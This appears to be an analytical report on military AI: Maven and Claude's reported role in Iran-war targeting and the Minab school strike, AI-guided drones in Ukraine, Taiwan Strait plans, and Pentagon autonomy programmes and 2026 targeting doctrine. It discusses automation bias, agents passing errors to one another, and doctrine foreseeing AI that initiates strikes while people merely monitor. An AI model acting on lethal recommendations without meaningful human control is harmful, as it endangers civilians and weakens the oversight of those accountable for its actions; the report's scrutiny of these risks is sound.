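The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google, its original AI contractor, let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. The data company Palantir now builds the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the system also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles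 strike plans. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time.

US Central Command ran the war. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" and that people made the final decisions on what to strike and when. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how well Maven had performed.

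The role of Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI model, is less certain. Hours before the war, the administration had ordered agencies to phase it out after a dispute over its permitted uses, but the military was still using it inside Maven. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets during the preparations, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Military Times adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. These accounts are compatible if Claude mainly ranked and described what other software had found, but no official has published an account of which system did what.

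A lawyer's review is supposed to be a separate check on the target. If the same system proposes a target and writes the legal case for attacking it, the case the lawyer reviews may repeat the system's original error.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. But time may not always be the main problem. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that lists suspected combatants, claimed that operators had only seconds for each decision. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and put more weight on the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. Whoever sets that level has more control over who is killed than the operator who approves each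 target.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media claim that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

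The site had changed long before the war. Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found that the school had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area that was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website.

The Pentagon had still not released its investigation by 26 November 2026, so this account relies on officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. One official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. KEYT reported that Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April. It also reported that an official attributed the later delay to a need to examine further what had happened, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

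These accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the inquiry, says that American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

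The accounts of AI's part are harder to reconcile:

- Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets.
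- Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that personnel ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays this claim.
- Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
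- Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with stale data.

Bloomberg's sources say that staff trusted software to warn them, while CNN's say that staff disregarded a warning. Both could be true if the alerts were in one program and the misplaced trust was in another. Staff who expected a warning that never came need better software or a better understanding of it, but no software will help a commander who has decided there is no time to heed its warnings.

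None of this establishes that AI chose the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. The longer summaries in Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express do not include that claim, and The New Indian Express states that the reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. The public record also does not establish whether Claude ranked the site, who approved it, how long they had or what they saw on the screen.

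If a person approved the Minab strike, as the retired general David Petraeus believes, then it met the in-the-loop standard. It would still have failed any serious version of meaningful human control, because the approver did not know what the building was. A few minutes with a public satellite map might have raised doubts. The 14.4 minutes calculated above would have left time for this check if someone had made it part of the job.

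The law requires more than a person's approval of a strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. The mission's report is not binding, and neither its conclusion nor Human Rights Watch's depends on whether AI was involved.

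### Can automation reduce civilian harm?

Defenders of automation can cite Minab as a reason for more of it. The clues were available, and software is better than tired people at the tedious work of comparing thousands of old database entries with recent images. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that more AI might help, for example by automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it, according to a source cited by Bloomberg.

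Automation bias is much less dangerous when the machine is used to flag problems with a strike than when it is used to recommend targets. A reviewer who trusts a false alarm delays a strike on a legitimate target, while one who trusts a false recommendation may kill a classroom of children. The remaining danger is that people come to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a target is safe to hit, which is close to what Bloomberg's sources describe at Central Command.

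There is little evidence that automation has reduced harm to civilians. The clearest reported benefit in the Iran war went to American aircrews. The Washington Institute cites an Air Force general who said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That probably saved lives, but faster warnings to pilots don't show much about whether automation helps identify schools.

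In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's introduction in Somalia from December 2017 and found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm, which instead increased. This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes the software assisted, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

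Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people then misjudged who was inside and attacked three civilians.

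Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing tasks, he said, can speed up such errors. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. He also thinks that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. For Palantir's new tools, that would mean counting the targets they disqualify, finding out how many really were civilian, and investigating the strikes that went ahead without an alarm.

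## Why both militaries want autonomy

Flying drones remotely keeps people out of danger, so protecting crews is not in itself a reason for autonomy. After an American F-15E was shot down over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, the rescue of its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS. Either a remotely piloted or an autonomous aircraft would have made that rescue unnecessary.

American analysts make four arguments for giving software some of the pilot's work in a war over Taiwan: jamming can cut the link to a remote pilot, drones are starting to outnumber the people who can fly them, some attacks arrive too fast for a person to respond, and cheap weapons force the enemy to spend more than the attacker. The evidence on Chinese thinking is more indirect. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, judged that the PLA could launch drone swarms at ships from land, sea or air,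 and that PLA researchers search US defence publications for weaknesses in American drones.

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of these claims, because both sides jam heavily and send up drones in enormous numbers.

### Jamming

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200–300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose contact with the drone in the last seconds before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

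Last-stage guidance gets around this by having software on the drone steer the final approach. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on to it. The software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers until impact, even if the link to the pilot is lost. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that the range at which the software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. The longer range lets the drone lock on well outside the jammer's reach, rather than at its edge. A person still chooses the target, so the drone remains a semi-autonomous weapon.

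According to the same CSIS paper, guidance of this kind raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems, so these figures are closer to an informed estimate than a measurement. CSIS also calls the improvement three- to fourfold, which is right only if the starting point is 20%. A strike counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank but miss the part that would disable it.

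The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time. If the success rate with guidance software really is 70–80%, the software multiplies an expert's success rate by 1.4 to 2.7 and an average pilot's by at least 4.7. Much of its benefit therefore comes from making ordinary pilots more effective.

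Ukrainian drone pilots disagree about how well AI targeting works. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex said he could never have hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away without the guidance. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. CSIS describes two commercial systems as performing much better, with hits on targets moving at 64 and 80 kilometres an hour, though these results may come from good terrain and weather.

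Ukraine's use of AI-enhanced drones has grown quickly from a very low base. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it acquired that year. CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated to Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, though Kyiv had published no target. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones, such as the American-made Hornet, to 2026. An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026), a defence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian supply vehicles by drones of the Hornet's range in May 2026. These two figures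 cannot be used to calculate a hit rate, because they cover different months and analysts can count only the strikes they can see.

People still seem to fly most drones by hand. CSIS's 2026 paper describes the typical Ukrainian or Russian strike as having one pilot per drone. Production and strike totals also suggest this. Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and Ukrainian defence officials claim that drones struck more than 800,000 targets that year, as Osborne reports in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. Between five and six drones were therefore built for every target struck. The comparison is crude, since some drones were never launched and others attacked the same target, but if most of the fleet had been hitting 70–80% of the time, the number of targets struck would probably have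 been much higher.

An alternative to autonomy is to control a drone through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it. The drone can't be jammed, and its pilot keeps full control until impact. Bohdan expected these drones to become more common, and Russia uses them too. The cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly, so it works well against jamming at the front line but is poorly suited to reaching a ship 80 kilometres out to sea.

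### The supply of pilots

Suppose, for illustration, that a force wants 1,000 drones in the air at once. A single FPV strike can occupy a crew of three to six today, and at that rate the force would need 3,000 to 6,000 people on duty. With one pilot per drone, it would need 1,000 people on duty, or 3,000 to cover a full day in eight-hour shifts. If each person supervised 20 drones, it would need 50 people on duty, or 150 for the day.

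The reduction in staff is large, but it depends on how much each supervisor has to decide. If each drone found a possible target every ten minutes, a supervisor with 20 drones would receive two requests a minute and have 30 seconds for each, with no time left to watch anything else. One supervisor can manage 20 drones if targets are rare, if the supervisor approves requests in groups, or if the drones attack without approval. The last option requires the fewest people, but it makes the drones autonomous weapons.

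Ukraine has not shown that one person can run 20 attack drones in combat. In 2025 CSIS found that swarming was still limited to small experiments. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all of the machines remotely. In a later paper, CSIS is inconsistent about Russia, writing first that nobody has fielded a drone that handles the whole mission by itself and then that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

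Ukraine's experience does show that partial autonomy can help a force get more hits from the pilots it already has. If 1,000 ordinary sorties produce 150 hits and 1,000 guided sorties produce 750, the same pilots score five times as many hits, even though each still flies one drone at a time. Training is also shorter. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual FPV flying takes a great deal of practice. These gains matter to Ukraine because Russia has more soldiers, and they would matter to the United States because any pilots it needed on or near Taiwan would have to get there and survive.

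### Reaction time

The claim about speed is the oldest of the four and, when applied to its original case of last-ditch missile defence by guns such as Phalanx, the least disputed. The newer argument is that drones will create the same problem in more places, because a defender can face dozens of objects at once in a large mixed attack. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that American forces facing Chinese swarms would need AI to help identify threats and assign weapons to them.

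Even short signal delays matter for Ukraine's interceptor drones, which chase and ram other drones. CSIS reports that FPV pilots can have signal delays of two to three seconds. An interceptor flying at 175 miles an hour, the top speed of one American model, covers 155 to 235 metres in that time. A pilot with that much delay would be steering towards a place the target had already left. Some links are faster, but software on board the interceptor avoids the delay altogether.

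The combat evidence is still thin. Varenikova (2026), writing in the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025. Russia launched about 5,300 drones of this type in October 2025 alone. The strikes show that the method can work, but not that it can work at the scale of the attacks.

Speed also justifies autonomy much better for some uses than for others. An incoming missile leaves no time for deliberation, and shooting at it rarely endangers civilians, though Patriot batteries killed friendly aircrew in accidents in 2003. A commander hunting a supply truck or a freighter can usually take another minute to decide. The urgency in those cases comes mostly from choosing to try to strike more targets per hour than the enemy, not from the limits of human reflexes.

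### The cost exchange

American forces have at times shot down drones worth roughly $50,000 with interceptors that cost millions of dollars, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think Tank Warns US Is Unprepared for Mass Drone Threats*. The table works through an illustrative attack in which the attacker sends 100 such drones, at a total cost of $5 million, and the defender destroys them all. For the cheap interceptor, the table uses the price that *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) gives for the Surveyor, a drone that has shot down thousands of Russian attack drones.

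| Defence | Defender's bill | Defender's spending per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| One $2 million missile per drone | $200 million | $40 |
| Two $15,000 interceptor drones per attacking drone | $3 million | $0.60 |
| Two $15,000 interceptors for each of 90 drones, one $2 million missile for each of the other 10 | $22.7 million | $4.54 |

The cost exchange favours the attacker only while the defender has no cheap countermeasure. A partial countermeasure is not enough, because the ten missiles in the bottom row of the table account for almost nine-tenths of the cost.

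The number of interceptors limits a ship's defense more than their price does. A captain should fire a $2 million missile if it saves a $2 billion warship. But even a heavily defended destroyer carries a limited supply of interceptors, and an attacker who can make it fire them all at cheap drones can follow up with more capable weapons.

Attackers also waste many drones. A study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that about 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets when they saturate or break through Russian defences, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At that rate, getting one $50,000 drone to its target costs about $500,000. That can still be worth the money. Plichta's *Precise mass in action* found that Ukraine's campaign up to January 2025 imposed severe costs on Russia even though air defences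 could shoot the drones down.

The same holds for Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that costs $30,000–35,000. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) relays Russia's claim that it hits 77.7% of the time. The cost argument doesn't depend on that figure, which comes from a party to the war. Even at a 10% hit rate, each hit would cost at most $350,000, while the artillery and radars it targets often cost several million.

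It is less clear that this is an argument for autonomy, since a cheap drone can fly to fixed coordinates without recognising anything. Autonomy helps mainly by reducing the number of drones wasted. CSIS's interviewees say that one or two guided drones can do a job that would otherwise take eight or nine. Guidance saves money if it costs less than the drones it saves, and on those figures it very probably does at the front line in Ukraine.

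### The Taiwan Strait

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, has said he wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" and make a Chinese invasion force miserable for a month while other American forces arrive. The drones for this would have to be rather different from the ones used in Ukraine. The war there is largely fought on land, as the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns in *Aquatic Tiger* (2026).

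Distance is the main reason both militaries want autonomy. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) used a tabletop exercise, in which experts talk through their moves, to explore how each side might use drones in an invasion. It concluded that geography puts the United States at a serious disadvantage because its drones need long range and endurance and will inevitably cost more than those in Ukraine. That weakens the cost argument on the American side. China can launch from its own coast and already has a large and varied fleet of relatively inexpensive drones, so CNAS judged it better placed than either the United States or Taiwan. Because the exercise was meant to develop new ways of using drones, it is better evidence of what each side would need than of who would win. CNAS concluded that drones alone would not win the war.

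One remedy is to put short-range drones on Taiwan before a war starts. CNAS suggested that Washington consider this, while acknowledging the political risk. Another is to make Taiwan responsible for the hellscape, as Pettyjohn and Campbell of CNAS propose in a 2026 paper. The paper, which is a concept with some calculations rather than a war game, divides the approaches to the island into four layers, beginning 80 kilometres out.

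Fighting over the last 5 kilometres before the beach would be most like the fighting in Ukraine, so most of the Ukrainian evidence on last-stage guidance applies there. Landing craft would come in waves of about 20 and take around ten minutes to cross, within sight of soldiers on the shore. A drone pilot could pick out a craft and lock on, and the drone would finish the attack even if the landing force jammed its link to the pilot.

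It applies much less in the outer layer. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that jamming would leave Taiwan knowing roughly where the fleet was but unable to track individual ships, so the weapons would have to find targets with their own sensors. They calculate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles could damage about ten ships in a Chinese navy that has more than 140 major surface combatants. The drones alone would hit only two or three, so most of the damage would come from the missiles, and Taiwan has few of them.

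Navigation is also harder over water. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its long-range drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). The open strait has none of these features, so a drone would need another method until it came within sight of a coast or a ship. Ukraine has sunk large Russian warships in the Black Sea with uncrewed boats, which is encouraging for Taiwan but weak evidence for autonomy at sea. In 2025 CSIS still listed extending autonomous functions to sea and undersea vehicles as a challenge.

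Weather may favour the defender more in a Chinese landing than it does in Ukraine. Russian infantry use bad weather to advance despite the drones. A landing force would struggle to do the same because it needs calm seas to get its craft ashore. Rough water would hamper the defender's small uncrewed boats, but it would probably also delay the invasion they were meant to stop.

### Decoys, stockpiles and infantry

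Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese militia vessels to try to mislead the drones with radar reflectors, false radio signals and false heat sources. Ukrainian engineers deal with Russian decoys by retraining their software on fresh combat footage, but nobody has footage of a Chinese invasion fleet under attack. In the first days of a war, which may be decisive, the software would depend on peacetime images and guesses. Drones would also be vulnerable to high-power microwaves, which attack a drone's electronics instead of its radio link, so the ability to fly without a pilot doesn't make a drone any safer from them.

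Misidentification is a more serious objection. Under the hellscape concept, weapons attack any ship they encounter in the zone rather than choosing the most valuable ones. China plans to requisition civilian vessels to carry troops and supplies. A drone's camera cannot see who is on board, so it cannot distinguish a ferry full of soldiers, which is a lawful target, from a similar ferry trying to get out of the way, which is not. According to CSIS, one Ukrainian guidance kit can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. This helps when soldiers are using civilian vehicles, but recognising a vehicle does not show who is driving it. Closing an area to shipping reduces the danger only if everyone has heard the warning and been able to leave.

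Autonomy does little to relieve shortages. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that Taiwan can produce 8,000–10,000 small drones a year. They give Ukraine's output as both 200,000 a month and 4.5 million in 2025. These figures are inconsistent, but even at the lower rate, Ukraine builds as many drones in a day and a half as Taiwan does in a year. If guidance made each Taiwanese drone worth five unguided ones, a year's production would still equal only about a week of Ukraine's. Ukraine also receives supplies over land, whereas Taiwan's would have to cross the sea. CSIS's *Lights Out?*, which drew on 26 war games of a Chinese blockade, found that China could inflict serious hardship by targeting the island's energy supply. Drone factories need electricity, so this could also reduce drone production.

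The United States has its own shortage, in munitions. It fired thousands of Patriot and other interceptors in the Iran war, and CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* describes a dispute over whether enough munitions remain to defend Taiwan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win* reports that an earlier CNAS war game ended with heavy losses on both sides and suggested that logistics were crucial. Better software can help a ship choose which drone to shoot at, but it can't replace the interceptors the ship has fired.

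The strongest warning from Ukraine is against using drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones systematically attack Russian forces. He considers this effective, but he thinks Ukraine has relied on drones to make up for shortages of other weapons and, worst of all, of recruits. Russian soldiers slip through the thin defences in groups of two to five, and Russia has copied Ukraine's drone tactics. Relying on fewer kinds of weapon has also made Ukraine's defence easier to plan against. Taiwan's armed forces are already chronically short of personnel and insufficiently trained, and their soldiers would have to stop any Chinese troops who got past the drones.

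## How American military planning is changing

American war plans still depend mainly on small numbers of very capable crewed ships and aircraft, each of which takes years to replace. Since 2014, successive Pentagon leaders have tried to add large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons, but their plans have grown much faster than deliveries.

### From the Third Offset to Replicator

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort that became known as the Third Offset. An offset, in Pentagon usage, is a technological lead that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. Nuclear weapons offset the Soviet army's size in the 1950s, followed by precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia were building their own precision weapons, and Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, looked to AI and autonomy for the next lead. He mostly envisioned machines that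 would help people fight.

The Third Offset set no target for numbers of drones, so it is hard to say whether it succeeded. The Pentagon dropped the name after the change of administration in 2017. The force itself looked much the same, but the initiative produced Project Maven and the office now called the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy commercial technology.

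In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, promised that the Replicator initiative would field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for a commander to accept losing. She presented the initiative as an answer to the PLA's advantage in ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on it over two years. If all of that money had gone on 4,000 systems, they would have cost an average of $250,000 each, far less than a fighter but five times the price of a $50,000 attack drone.

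Press reports put the number of drones delivered by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds. The exact figure is uncertain because the Pentagon kept much of the programme secret, but there is no public evidence that it met the target. The reports blamed designs that proved unreliable, expensive or slow to build, and a lack of software that could coordinate drones from different manufacturers. Replicator's defenders can reply that Hicks also meant it to teach the Pentagon to buy faster, and that it could miss its target and still speed up the next attempt. That attempt was assigned to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* describes the group as essentially Replicator's successor.

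In June 2024, Admiral Paparo publicly described a wartime use for these drones. In his "hellscape", uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft would hold up an invasion fleet in the strait. The Pentagon has not published the plan, so outsiders cannot check how many drones it needs. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that 100 attack drones in a mixed raid would hit two or three ships. At that rate, if Replicator had delivered 500 comparable drones, they would have hit perhaps 10 to 15 ships in a navy with more than 140 major surface combatants. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that hundreds of drones are far too few for a month of fighting.

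### Treating drones as ammunition

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed bureaucracy for the slow progress. In a memo of 10 July 2025, "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance", he told the services to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, instead of durable property. Units that have to account for every lost drone will fly them cautiously and rarely practise the one-way attacks that are routine in Ukraine. Hegseth also let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones themselves. He wanted every squad to have expendable drones by the end of fiscal 2026, starting with units in the Indo-Pacific.

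That deadline fell on 30 September 2026. The next day, Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, signed an order that suggests the Army was still short of drone operators. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), Telle ordered officials to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units. He also told the Army staff to work out quickly how autonomous systems would fit into at least six existing types of unit, including armour, engineers and supply. The deadline for some larger machines, such as autonomous combat vehicles and systems for clearing minefields, is fiscal 2028.

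The memo led to a purchasing programme called Drone Dominance, in which manufacturers compete in rounds called gauntlets. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to order 30,000 one-way attack drones at about $5,000 each in the first round, and 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last. At their 2025 rate, Ukrainian manufacturers would build the first order in two and a half days. The comparison is a little unfair because Ukraine is fighting for its survival and the United States is not, but a war over Taiwan might not leave American manufacturers time to catch up.

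DIU has since added a $500 million challenge for longer-range strike drones to the second round, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. Drones for the Pacific will need that range. In the same article, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS warns that the technology for operating drones with little or no human help does not yet work as well as promised. The Pentagon may therefore get its cheap drones before it gets the software that would let a few people operate them all.

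### The AI strategy and the command network

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy as one of three memoranda. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) says that together they set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. The strategy created seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader. The Department of War (2026) required those leaders to demonstrate progress to the deputy secretary every month and to give users a first version within six months. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after.

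Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. The strategy covers both software that drafts memos, where this judgement is reasonable because someone can correct a bad draft, and software that helps choose targets, where it is much harder to defend.

The older and larger idea behind the strategy is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), an effort to connect every service's sensors to every service's weapons. The services built their networks separately. If a Navy aircraft detected a landing ship that only an Army missile battery could reach, staff might have to pass the details by voice or retype them from one system into another. Under CJADC2 the attack would go roughly like this:

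1. The aircraft's report enters a shared store of data in a format that all the services can read.
2. Software combines it with other reports of the same ship and estimates where the ship is heading.
3. The software lists the weapons within range, checks how many missiles each unit has left, and recommends one.
4. A commander approves the match, and the order goes directly to the battery.

Hicks said in February 2024 that the Pentagon had a first, minimal version of the network working. It would speed up the targeting cycle, but only while its links survive, and Chinese planners intend to attack those links first. Autonomous drones are partly insurance against the network's failure. The Pentagon is paying for both. DefenseScoop reports a request of $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 in fiscal 2027, of which about $54 billion appears to be for autonomous systems. That would leave about $4.5 billion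 for the rest of AI and CJADC2.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched the second Pace-Setting Project, a set of AI agents for managing battles. An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task without a person prompting each step. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the commands for the Pacific and Latin America among the partners. The launch came within the six-month limit, though a press release is weaker evidence of progress than a demonstration. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the network would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

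CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* traces the American staff system back to Napoleon and argues that large central headquarters are too slow and too easy for China to disrupt with missiles and cyberattacks. Smaller staffs with AI agents could combine intelligence, assess threats and recommend actions in minutes instead of days, and their headquarters would be easier to hide.

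The main difficulty is that agents can pass errors to one another. Suppose one agent labels a ferry as a troop carrier, a second picks a missile to strike it, and a third drafts the order and the legal justification. The commander sees three consistent documents and may treat them as independent confirmation, though all three depend on the first agent's mistake. In a traditional staff, some of those documents would come from people who had looked at the picture themselves.

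The Pentagon is also trying to fill the software gap that hurt Replicator. In January 2026, DIU, DAWG and the Navy opened a competition, worth up to $100 million, for an "orchestrator" that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of drones from different manufacturers. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led DAWG, wanted commanders to be able to direct machines "through plain language". Companies test their software with operators in the field, and those that fail a round drop out. The competition was still running after September 2026.

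Commands in plain language make the software easier to use but can obscure who chose the target. A commander who tells the fleet to stop any landing ship that crosses a certain line has left the software to select the targets. The commander might think of this as giving an order to a human crew and not notice that they had released an autonomous weapon.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting manual in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the latest edition the public can read is from 2018. That edition sets out six steps, from find to assess. Although the April text is unclassified, the Pentagon has not released it, so outsiders depend on the passages Bloomberg News quoted in June.

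A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts that these will evolve into systems in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them.

The size of this change depends on what counts as an action. If the software mistakenly turns a satellite towards an unidentified ship, it wastes a few minutes of the satellite's time, but if it mistakenly sends a missile, it may kill a ferry full of people before the person monitoring it has read the screen. The published passages don't distinguish between these cases, as a sensible manual would, though the unpublished text may.

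The doctrine states that the pace of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is direct evidence that American planners cite rivalry as a reason to reduce the human role, but weaker evidence that rivalry is the cause. The same manual expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it and to raise the tempo of operations, and a military would want both even against an enemy without AI. The doctrine also leaves the decision to others, since it says only that such systems "may" be required.

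The doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It says the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It also warns against depending on AI output without human oversight, because the algorithms take in intelligence at a speed and scale far beyond human capacity. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting says that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law of war.

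The last of these points is the hardest to reconcile with AI that initiates actions. A commander who orders an attack can answer for its timing. If software starts the attack and the commander has twenty seconds to object, the commander is answering mainly for the earlier decision to switch the software on. That can be a fair basis for responsibility, as it is with Phalanx, but only if the commander knew at the time of that decision what the software was likely to do.

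The doctrine also gives reasons to expect AI to prevent mistakes, for instance by comparing data from several sensors to confirm a report. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the key updates were the AI chapter and a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm, and that they came out of a process lasting several years. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision drew on the Iran war.

The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing today's systems and the chapter describes future ones. The reply also doesn't specify which decisions are critical. As a promise, it would be stronger than the written policy, Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person in the loop for every attack. But an official's statement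 to a reporter is not binding, and the Pentagon could change its practice without breaking any published rule.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) on 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Normally, the services recruit, train and equip American forces, while combatant commands such as Indo-Pacific Command lead them in war. AutoWarCom would be a combatant command with some of a service's powers, including its own staff, budget and authority to buy equipment. Congress gave Special Operations Command a similar arrangement in 1987.

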